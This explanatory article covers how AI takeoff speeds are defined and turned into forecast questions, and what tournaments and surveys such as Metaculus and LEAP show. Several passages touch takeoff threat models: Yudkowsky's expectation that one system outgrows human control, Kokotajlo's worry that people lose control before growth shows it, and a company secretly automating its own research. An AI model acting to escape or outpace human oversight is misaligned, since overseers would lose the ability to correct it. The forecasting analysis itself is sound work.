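# How well experts forecast sudden jumps in AI and other technologies: takeoff speeds as forecast questions, and what tournament scores show

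## What are takeoff speeds, step changes and calibration?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff means the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Takeoff speed is how long that transition takes, or how sharply progress accelerates during it. No takeoff has been completed, so people have argued about its likely speed mostly from models and analogies. Forecasting tournaments provide another kind of evidence. Participants give probabilities for events with a deadline, and the organisers later score them against what happened. In several tournaments since 2021, experts and skilled generalists have forecast AI progress, and enough of the questions now have answers to compare their forecasts with what happened.

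### Takeoff and its three speeds

Much of the argument goes back to late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky expected a single system to outgrow the rest of the world's ability to control it, while Hanson expected many projects to advance more or less together.

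The terms slow, moderate and fast takeoff come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom measures the time from when a machine reaches roughly human level to when it reaches "strong superintelligence", defined as "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal" (quoted in the online guide *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*). A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

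Takeoff speed matters because it determines how much anyone can do while takeoff is under way. Governments can respond to a takeoff that lasts decades, and engineers can test each system before they build a stronger one. If takeoff lasts only hours, almost everything depends on the project that reaches advanced AI first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, extends the worry to every decision people would have to make in such a period, because they would have far less time than human institutions normally need.

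Bostrom's case for expecting speed rests on a fraction. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's 2014 guide to the chapter, gives it as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power, the top of the fraction, is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance, the bottom, is how much effort a given improvement takes. Optimization power should grow once machines reach human level, because success attracts money and talent. It should grow faster still after what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point where the system does most of the work of improving itself, so that each gain adds to the effort behind the next. Recalcitrance may fall at the same time, for instance because a machine that reads quickly could absorb what human civilization has already written. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, but he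 did not rule out a slow one.

The guide's author did not think the argument held, mainly because of doubts about how a project would reach the crossover. Suppose Google makes web search 10% faster. If its staff spend half a percent of their working hours on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement comes barely sooner. A project has to produce most of its own inputs before its improvements speed up later ones by much. A comment below the guide adds that a machine would probably have read most of the internet before reaching human level, so it could not then make a sudden jump by reading it. Language models have since developed in that order.

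Experts at the time leaned towards a slower transition than Bostrom did. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked them to assume that machines of about human level exist, and to estimate the chance that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow. The median answer was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. Respondents from conferences on general AI gave 15% and 90%, while a group of the field's most-cited authors gave 5% and 50%. The survey treated the two-year figure as the probability of a fast takeoff, but Bostrom's own book classes two years as a moderate takeoff. The book also uses a considerably later end point, a machine that outmatches all of humanity combined.

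### Arrival date, trend and jump

People often confuse three claims about AI: that some ability will arrive soon, that progress towards it is steep, and that progress will jump.

An arrival date is the day a measure crosses some threshold. Writers on AI usually call forecasts of such dates "timelines". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that the median expert in a large 2023 survey expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years sooner than the median a year earlier. That large shift in the expected date is compatible with either smooth progress or one sudden leap.

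A step change, or jump, is progress far above what the earlier trend predicted. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new device now takes it to 800. Those 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is worth 95 years.

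A forecast question might ask, at the start of those five years, whether the measure will reach 700 by the end of them. The device gets there by a jump. A measure that had been rising steadily by 20 units a year would also get there, and extending the trend would have predicted it. The answer is yes in both cases, so a forecaster who had given 3% would score equally badly in each, despite facing a real surprise in the first and simply misreading a trend in the second.

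A trend break, unlike a jump, is a lasting change in the slope of the measure. One invention can bring both. Superconductors carry current without resistance, but only when cold, and researchers track the highest temperature at which any of them works. In 1987 a new compound raised that record by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record also began to climb by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41.

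Most progress that looks dramatic is smaller than this. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of computer chess, where a visible leap in 2007 equalled a little over five years of earlier progress. The size of a jump also depends on the curve one draws through the earlier points. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven jumps of ten years or more between 1637 and 1876 against linear or exponential trends, but none against a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster than an exponential. The choice of measure matters just as much. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that some abilities of language models seem to appear suddenly when researchers mark answers as right or wrong, but improve smoothly when they score the probability that the model gave to the right answer.

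The word "slow" has made all this harder to follow. Hanson's view is usually called "slow" takeoff, yet he thought machine intelligence might double the world's economic output within months. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon points out that when progress is smooth, people use AI to build more AI early on, so a "slow" takeoff may finish at an earlier date. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

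### Forecasting tournaments

Predictions in ordinary debate are hard to check. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) observe that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%, and that forecasters who seem wrong can always claim the event nearly happened or is merely late. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, had spent years trying to prevent such vagueness and excuses. His 2005 study collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on matters such as the stability of states and the risk of war. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. However, they were not competing in a formal contest, and Tetlock had to promise them anonymity, so the study reflected their ordinary effort and perhaps not their best.

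In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a contest in which five teams of academics and companies recruited thousands of volunteers to answer about a hundred questions a year on world affairs. Every day each team sent its probabilities to an independent evaluator, who scored them by the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that it beat the plain average of a control group's forecasts by 60%. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, the US government's account, puts the gain at about 70% over its benchmark.

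Each year the project named its top 2% of forecasters superforecasters and placed them in elite teams. Some of the experts the project consulted expected these forecasters' scores to fall back towards the average, as they would if the high scores had been due to luck. The scores did not fall back from one year to the next, which is the main reason to think that superforecasters have a skill.

Later contests included both superforecasters and domain experts, whom the organisers choose for their knowledge of a subject rather than their forecasting record. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 brought together 169 people from both groups, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The same institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that began in 2025, has more than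 330 computer scientists, industry specialists, economists and policy experts. It also has 60 superforecasters, some of whom took part in the IARPA contest, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The two labels describe how people were selected, so a superforecaster may know little about machine learning and a leading AI researcher may never have had a numerical forecast scored.

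AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives an example question from the IARPA contest: would a violent incident in the South China Sea kill at least one person during 2013? Scoring it requires deciding, for example, whether a drowning after two boats collide counts, and whose report to use. Resolution criteria are the written rule that settles such matters in advance by naming the source and date that will decide the question. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions reminding question writers that the source must exist on the day of resolution.

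A hypothetical AI question is whether the top program on a particular chess rating list will be rated 200 points higher at the end of next year than at the end of this year. The criteria would specify the list, the edition, and what the organisers will do if nobody publishes that edition in time.

### Calibration and discrimination

A good forecaster needs two qualities, and they can come apart. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten happens. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the events that do not. (Some writers call discrimination "resolution", as *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) does, which is awkward in a field where resolution also means settling a question.)

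Suppose Ann and Ben forecast the same ten events, and two of them happen. Ann gives each event a 20% chance. Her calibration is perfect because two in ten is 20%, but her forecasts don't help someone who wants to know which two events to prepare for. Ben gives 60% to the two events that happen and 40% to the other eight. His discrimination is perfect because he gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. But his calibration is poor, because all the events he puts at 60% happen and none of those he puts at 40% do.

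Ten questions are too few to be sure of either quality. Even if 20% were exactly the right probability for each event and the events were independent, exactly two would happen only about 30% of the time. There is an 11% chance that none would happen and a 12% chance that four or more would. So Ann could be just as good a forecaster and still look badly calibrated. The IARPA forecasters answered hundreds of questions, so Tetlock and colleagues could report with some confidence that the Good Judgment Project's members were about as free of overconfidence as weather forecasters.

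### Why sudden jumps are the hard case

The right probability for a large jump is usually small. AI Impacts examined 38 trends that it picked because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and only 1.4% of new data points were clear jumps of a hundred years or more. A sensible forecaster with no special information would therefore start at about 1%, or lower for a trend that wasn't picked this way. People disagree about whether the figure should be higher for AI. AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a large jump in AI convincing, but it called the question open.

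Small probabilities are very hard to check. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten unrelated jumps a 1% chance and another gives each a 5% chance. The chance that no jump occurs is 90% if the first forecaster is right and 60% if the second is. No jumps is therefore the most likely result either way, and it would barely help show which forecaster was right. It would also make it impossible to judge discrimination, which is whether forecasters give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

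Jumps also tend to cluster, because one event can move several measures at once. The 88 jumps of ten years or more in the AI Impacts collection came from only 63 events. The Eiffel Tower, for example, broke the trends for both the tallest structure and the tallest freestanding structure. Likewise, ten questions about AI benchmarks may all depend on a single new model, in which case they are closer to one test than to ten.

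The older tournaments help little here because their organisers left such events out. The IARPA contest used questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%, and the 2026 instructions for question writers ask for 5% to 95%. These ranges make sense for ranking forecasters quickly, but they mean that superforecasters earned their name on questions with middling probabilities. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to extreme risks, where feedback may take decades, and they recommend special practice at judging probabilities below 1%.

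No AI takeoff has occurred, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts of general AI against which to check calibration. Forecasters can build a record only on smaller, nearer events, such as a benchmark score or a chess rating. How useful that record is for judging takeoff forecasts depends on how closely those events track the speed of a takeoff.

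## How can slow, moderate and fast takeoff be made into questions that resolve?

A forecast question about takeoff speed needs a quantity to measure, a rule for which values count as slow or fast, and a source that will report the quantity. People have proposed six main ways of doing this. The published measures capture only part of what people mean by takeoff, and nobody publishes most of the measures that come closest to it.

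### The time between two milestones

Bostrom defines slow, moderate and fast takeoff by how long it takes to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, so a question writer only has to replace those two end points with events that people can date.

The best-known attempt is a question on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) asks how long it will take after weak artificial general intelligence (AGI) "before the first superintelligent AI is created". In 2026 the median forecast was 28.1 months, from 357 forecasters, which is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. The combined forecast gave a one-in-four chance of a gap under 8.5 months and a one-in-four chance of a gap over 117 months, almost ten years. In July 2025 Metaculus showed a 1.2% chance of a gap of less than about a day and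 a 12.1% chance of one longer than fifty years. The median for casens's question was 42.2 months in November 2024, so it fell by a third in under two years.

The weakness is in the end points. To count as weak AGI, a system must, among other things, pass a certain kind of Turing test and do well on a school mathematics exam after training on fewer than ten such exams. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. A system could be doing valuable research long before anyone tests it on that game. The measured takeoff period would then start late, and takeoff would look faster than it was.

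The end point has the opposite problem. The question defines superintelligence as AI that can do any task humans could do in 2021 as well as the best humans could, or can learn to do so within a week. These tasks include professional sport and food preparation, so slow progress in robotics could add years to the measured takeoff even after AI had surpassed every scientist.

The forecast also depends on the endpoint chosen. Barnett (2020), in *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asks instead about the first "superintelligent oracle", usually understood as a system that only answers questions. In October 2025 the median forecast was 22.4 months, ten months shorter than the median for superintelligent AI.

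Forecasting two dates separately and subtracting the medians can easily give a misleading takeoff speed. In 2026 Metaculus forecasters expected weak AGI in September 2027. Adding 28 months gives January 2030 for superintelligence. Yet they didn't expect the first "general AI system" until November 2030. That system must, among other things, assemble a model car, which a superintelligence should also be able to do. The forecasts may not conflict, because medians can't simply be added when the distributions are this lopsided.

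### Whether world output doubles slowly first

In a 2018 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that doesn't require a definition of intelligence. Takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first single year in which output doubles, and fast otherwise. Even a slow takeoff would require growth averaging about 19% a year over those four years, compared with roughly 3% recently.

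Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018) closely follows the wording of Christiano's definition of slow takeoff. In April 2025 its 221 forecasters gave slow takeoff a 57% chance. The question closes to new forecasts in 2030 and should resolve in 2050. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and forecasters on Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) gave that a 61% chance in September 2025.

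These figures look odd beside the forecast for a third question. *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (Kiely, 2020) asks whether this will happen before 2050, and forecasters gave it only a 43% chance. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense requires a four-year doubling, so it can't be more likely than such a doubling over the same period. Presumably many of those who answered the first question assumed that one of the two doublings would happen, or were thinking of dates after 2050. The writer of such a question has to specify how it resolves if neither doubling happens by the deadline.

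Christiano's test also has no category for a moderate takeoff. The *Takeoff speeds report*, part of a 2023 study by the researcher Tom Davidson, instead compares successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. This example is fast by Davidson's test because one ratio is 4, but slow by Christiano's because the two-year doubling falls within a four-year interval that ends before the one-year doubling begins.

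History gives little guidance on where to set the threshold between takeoff speeds. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looked for cases in which world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found two, both before 3000 BC, for which output estimates are very rough.

The data exist, since bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publish estimates of world output every year. But smooth progress in AI can still count as fast under this test. A reply under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, considers a case where AI can replace people completely, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years,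 AI output grew from almost nothing to 100% of human output, which with a little human growth also doubled the total, so the takeoff only just counts as slow. If AI output instead grows fivefold every year, just as smoothly, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is a third of human output. Total output has then grown by only about half in the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast.

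In the reply, the author's probability of a fast takeoff rises from 30% to 40–50%, mostly because of cases near this boundary. According to the reply, the answer may also depend on how statisticians value AI research relative to other work. Price weights matter too. If AI makes half of a basket of goods, measured by cost, ten times cheaper and the price of the other half doesn't change, the basket's cost falls from 100 to 55. If AI made the first half ten thousand times cheaper, the cost would fall only slightly further, to about 50.

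### From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

Output depends on laws, factories and customers as well as on AI. To get closer to the technology, Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long it will take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Cognitive tasks here include the thinking in manual jobs, such as a plumber working out why a pipe leaks. Davidson gives each task a weight equal to its share of what people earned in 2020:

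weight of a task = pay people received for doing it / all pay

AI can "readily" do a task if adapting the work to AI would be profitable and take less than a year. Automating the task also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. The only thresholds Davidson gives for takeoff speed are that a month would be fast and fifty years would be slow.

The forecast comes from a model of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson's best guess is that training the second kind of AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, according to the summary from Open Philanthropy, which first published the study. The time between the two is that gap divided by the speed at which effective compute grows. In one of Davidson's illustrations, spending grows 30% a year, and computing per dollar and algorithms each improve 40%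 a year. With continuous compounding, these rates add up to 110%, and a 10,000-fold increase takes a little over eight years. The full model's median is three years, because investment rises and AI itself speeds up the work.

Nobody publishes the percentage of tasks that AI could automate, and Davidson says most quantities of this kind are not straightforward to measure. A forecast question could use AI revenue instead. Davidson estimates that automating 20% of cognitive work would add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, and automating 1% would add about $500 billion. But revenue depends on adoption and prices, so it would lag behind what AI could do, and competition between AI companies might keep it low permanently. The question also needs an exact percentage at which takeoff ends. If AI went from automating 20% of tasks to 99% in two years and took ten more to automate the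 last 1%, takeoff would last two years with a 99% threshold and twelve with a 100% threshold. Some organisers have a panel vote on such matters, but this creates other problems.

### Milestones in AI research and the pace of progress

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, focuses on the automation of AI research because it could make AI progress accelerate itself. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence arrive within months of each other during 2027. When they published it, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were later.

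Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define two milestones, and the time between them could measure takeoff speed. A company has the first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, once it would rather keep the AI and dismiss all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually every task. In November 2026 they thought the first would probably arrive in 2027 and gave the second a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so they took seriously a gap of months, which would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. No company will ever face the choice in the first definition, so somebody would have to judge what it would have chosen.

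The group also uses a multiplier for the pace of AI progress. Its estimate for November 2026 is 1.7, meaning that AI's contribution makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, so a year brings about twenty months' worth. The estimate rests on a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which judged that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Staff productivity has to rise by more than 1.7 times to speed up progress that much, because research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster staff don't add.

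There is no agreed multiplier at which takeoff becomes fast. Davidson suggests thresholds for a different quantity, measuring the time AI takes to go from doubling the world's cognitive output to multiplying it by ten. A question writer could borrow those two values, but would have trouble telling when the speed-up in progress had reached even 2. METR would not have been surprised by any total speed-up between 1.3 and 3, so in November 2026 a question about whether it had reached 2 would have had no clear answer. People could also disagree about how to calculate the multiplier. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the extra, the multiplier is 1.8, but taking 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 1.74. Either calculation depends on how fast the company would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe, and the company holds most of the evidence.

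### Jumps in years of earlier progress

Published measures of AI ability avoid this problem, because one can compare each new result with earlier ones. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the size of a jump as:

jump in years = (new score − previous record) / earlier yearly rate − years since the previous record

Subtracting the years that passed keeps catch-up after a long pause from counting as a jump. If a century passes without progress and then a century's normal progress arrives at once, the size of the jump is zero.

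Suppose an index of AI ability has been rising by 8 points a year and the record a year ago was 100. The trend would put the record at 108 now. If a new model scores 128, it is 20 points above the trend, which is a jump of 2.5 years of progress at 8 points a year.

Now suppose someone looks more closely at the history. The index stood at 50 ten years before the old record and at 68 four years before it. The rise of 8 points a year covers only those last four years. There are several reasonable ways to treat the same new model:

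| Choice | Calculation | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the last four years | 28 / 8 − 1 | 2.5 years |
| Exponential curve through the last four years | ln(128/100) / 0.096 − 1 | 1.6 years |
| Straight line through all ten years | 28 / 5 − 1 | 4.6 years |
| Points per dollar, if the new model costs 25% more to run | 2.4 / 8 − 1 | −0.7 years |

In the exponential row, 0.096 is the yearly growth rate that gets from 68 to 100 in four years. The last row assumes that earlier record models all cost a dollar per task. The new model costs $1.25 per task, so it gets 128 / 1.25 = 102.4 points per dollar, which is below the trend and therefore not a jump on that metric.

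AI Impacts made such choices by judgment. Its researchers usually drew straight lines or exponentials, and leaned towards exponentials in doubtful cases. They also picked the year in which each trend began. These choices can change the result far more than they do in the table. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

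AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it exceeds that. It doesn't match these sizes to takeoff speeds, and a 2.5-year jump would be too small for its list. For AI, the ten-year threshold may be impossible to reach on many measures. If scores rise 8 points a year, a ten-year jump requires a score 80 points above trend, which can't happen on a test with a maximum of 100 when the best model already scores 60.

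### A lasting change in slope

One can find a trend break by comparing the slope of a measure before and after some date. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining scores from many benchmarks, suits this well. So does METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a set success rate. People usually describe the slope of the time horizon by its doubling time.

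Nobody has settled how large a change makes a takeoff fast, so the question writer has to choose a threshold, such as a doubling time that halves and stays halved for a year. Some technologies have sped up by more than that. AI Impacts found that records for flight speed rose by 16 miles per hour a year before 1956 and by 129 afterwards. Book production in Western Europe went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43 years soon after the invention of printing.

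A single jump and a change in slope look the same at first. Suppose the time horizon is 8 hours and doubles every six months, so that it should reach 32 hours in a year, but it reaches 64. If this was a single jump and the old slope resumes, the horizon will be 256 hours a year later. If it now doubles every four months, it will be 512 hours. AI Impacts generally waited for a second surprise in a row before drawing a new trend, and a question about slope likewise needs to cover a period with several new models. Long horizons are also hard to measure, because once models can do nearly every task in a test set, the result depends on the few longest ones.

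### Writing the question

Vague questions about takeoff are easy to find. *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?*, on the play-money prediction site Manifold, requires superintelligence and major disruption within six months of the first AGI. The starting date is unclear because it depends on "general consensus" that an AI is an AGI. If only half the field thinks AGI arrived two years ago, the six months may already have passed or may not have begun.

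Other questions have clearer resolution criteria. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize winner* (2025), about a contest on an AI reasoning benchmark, specifies the leaderboard column where the answer will appear. Manifold's *Global GDP growth rate below 2.5% in 2025* uses the first IMF outlook published in 2026 that gives the final figure, so later revisions can't change the answer. *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year* includes a worked example with $100 trillion as the earlier record. Even so, the line between questions fit for a tournament and questions nobody can resolve is fairly arbitrary, according to the *Long list of AI questions*, compiled for Open Philanthropy.

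A first draft about jumps might read, "Will there be a sudden jump in AI capabilities in 2027?" A version that organisers could use is much longer:

> Will a model released in 2027 produce a jump of at least 2.5 years on the Epoch Capabilities Index? The organisers save a copy of Epoch AI's data file for the index on 4 January 2027 and on the first day of every month from February 2027 to March 2028. They use the January 2027 copy to choose two baseline models, the highest-scoring one released by the end of 2024 and the highest-scoring one released by the end of 2026. They read all scores, including those of the baseline models, from the copy of 1 March 2028. The earlier rate is the difference between the baseline models' scores divided by the years between their release dates. For each model released in 2027 that scores higher than every earlier model, the organisers divide its lead over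 the previous record by the earlier rate, then subtract the years between its release date and that of the previous record holder. The answer is yes if the result is 2.5 or more for any model, and no otherwise. If Epoch has no file online on 1 March 2028, or the file lacks a baseline model, the organisers use the latest earlier copy from 2028 that has both, and if there is none, they cancel the question and score nobody. The central estimate counts, whatever its margin of error. If a model has several entries, the highest counts, and if two models share a release date, only the higher-scoring one counts. If the file gives no release date, the developer's announcement decides. A model that the public can't use counts if Epoch lists it with a score.

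The short draft would leave the answer in dispute if the index rose from 100 to 128 during 2027 in four releases three months apart, each 7 points better than the last. Forecasters could argue for yes because the index ended the year 20 points above its old trend, or for no because no single model had surprised anyone, and both sides would be right about the facts. Under the longer rule, each release counts as 7 / 8 − 0.25, or about 0.6 years, so the answer is no. The answer would be yes if a single model had made the same 28-point climb a year after the previous record.

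The other clauses prevent smaller disputes. A laboratory may release a model in December that Epoch doesn't test until February, so the final copy comes from March. Epoch may also rescale its index. If every score doubled, 8 points a year would become 16 and a 20-point surprise would become 40, but the answer would still be 2.5 years because all the numbers come from one file. With the short draft, somebody could also cite a company's own benchmark, or a model that had only been demonstrated on stage.

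### What each definition misses

Suppose a company automates its own research in January, its systems far surpass its staff by October, and it sells none of them. World output would not change. The capability index and the time horizon would not show the change either, because outsiders would have no model to test. Davidson's measure would count it in principle, because it is based on what AI could do, but only if someone outside the company found out. The multiplier would show it most clearly, if the company published its figures.

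A question about world output would miss much of a fast takeoff even if the AI systems were on sale. In Davidson's growth model, an unlimited supply of thinking, with no new machines or technology, raises world output only about fourfold. Metaculus forecasters also seem to expect output to lag behind AGI. In 2026 their median forecast for world growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year, which would double output in about ten years, far slower than either of Christiano's doublings. On Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), one median forecast was that world output would first be 25% above every earlier year about four years after AGI. The spread was wide, with a one-in-four chance that this would happen at least a year and a half before AGI.

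Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that the delay could matter a great deal, because people might lose control of events before growth picks up. Kokotajlo uses the example of European conquest. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, while world output seemed to be on the same path as in antiquity. A commenter replied that growth within Europe was already unusual by then, with Britain's population rising 0.39% a year after 1500, against 0.14% in the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported the argument less than it had seemed to. The exchange suggests that a question about growth in the leading countries would give earlier notice than one about world growth.

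Yudkowsky's objection is more basic. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"*, he expects world output to stay on trend "up until the world ends abruptly". Nobody would then be left to resolve the question, so a forecaster who believed this could never get credit for being right.

Measuring takeoff by economic output can also make a slow takeoff look fast. If AI improved steadily for ten years while regulations kept it out of most industries, and governments then lifted those regulations all at once, output might double within a year without any sudden jump in AI's abilities.

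The capability measures have a different gap, because a point on an index has no fixed practical value. Lifland and colleagues infer that each extra point on Epoch's index has recently sped up AI software research more than the point before it. If so, the index could rise in a straight line while that research accelerated.

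## What happens when a panel votes on which speed occurred?

When nobody publishes a measure that would settle a question, organisers can have a group of experts vote on the answer later, which is called panel-vote or intersubjective resolution. In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute used this method for the broadest question about speed in LEAP, its repeated survey of AI experts. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel, at the end of 2030, would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress "as best matching the general level of AI progress".

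### The three scenarios

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe each scenario through several paragraphs of examples. The main ones are:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take an experienced person 8 hours | AI can do almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better, whatever the length of the job |
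| Fiction | Respectable short stories, but novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that a mainstream publisher could release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
| Cars | None can drive everywhere | Robotaxis go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers and can go off-road |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing |
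| Research | Breakthroughs come almost entirely from people | Rapid but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of work shrink to months, weeks or days |

The scenarios cover what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if the computing costs no more than a suitable professional of 2025 would have earned in the same time. If AI needed $10,000 of computing to do a freelance job that takes a person one day, that ability wouldn't count. The AI must also be reliable, which usually means at least as reliable as the people who did that work for a living in 2025.

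These scenarios describe how far AI has come by a certain date, not how long a transition takes, so despite their names they don't match Bostrom's speeds of takeoff. The correct vote would be "rapid" whether AI reached that level through five years of steady progress or in a single jump in 2030. The question also can't identify a completed takeoff. "Rapid" is the most advanced scenario, so a world with superintelligence would get the same label as one in which AI only slightly surpasses the best human workers.

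In December 2030 the institute will ask the panel, "Which scenario best matches the level of AI capabilities progress to date?" If the panel no longer exists or has changed a lot, the institute will recruit another that is 40% computer scientists. Only 22% of the experts who answered the first three surveys were computer scientists. This gap may not matter much, since Murphy and colleagues found few differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists.

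The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose rapid and 28% to choose slow, which leaves about half for moderate. The middle half of experts gave answers between 10% and 30% for rapid. Superforecasters expected 14% to choose rapid, and the public expected 26%. This was one of the few questions on which the public expected faster progress than the experts did.

In explaining their answers, some panelists drew different conclusions from the same evidence. One expert cited METR's time horizon to project that AI would do weeks or months of work by the late 2020s, and used this as part of a case for rapid progress. Another made nearly the same projection from the same trend but thought it "mostly seems like the moderate progress world". A vote in 2030 could similarly split over which description fits, even if the panelists agree about what software can do.

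### A vote share reported as a probability

When the institute published these results on 10 November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* also presented the figure as the odds of rapid progress according to experts. But the survey had asked for a share of votes, not the probability of the scenario. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed this out on 20 November in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, using an election as an analogy. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

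What a forecaster should answer depends on three beliefs:

expected share = P(rapid) × share voting rapid if it happens + P(not rapid) × share voting rapid if it doesn't

Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 25% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to vote rapid if it happens and 5% to do so if it doesn't. Her forecast for the share voting rapid is therefore 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 5%, or about 24%. A second forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate but expects the panel to disagree, with 12% voting slow, 64% moderate and 24% rapid. He also answers 24%, although he gives rapid progress no chance.

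The first forecaster's answer is also odd because she doesn't expect the share to be anywhere near 24%. She thinks it will be either 80% or 5%. Their weighted average is her best answer only because LEAP scores estimates like this by squared error, which penalizes one large miss more than several small ones. If the penalty were the size of the miss, her best answer would be 5%, the likelier result. So the same beliefs could lead to 24% or 5%, depending on a scoring rule that few people would think about in the middle of a survey.

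One can also start from the published 23% and solve for the probability the experts gave a rapid world. The answer depends on what share of the panel they expected to vote rapid in a rapid world and what share otherwise, and nobody asked them for those two numbers. If they shared the first forecaster's view of how the panel would vote, the probability was 24%, so the original report was nearly right. If they expected 90% of the panel to vote rapid in a rapid world and 20% otherwise, it was about 4%. If they expected 60% in a rapid world and zero otherwise, it was 38%.

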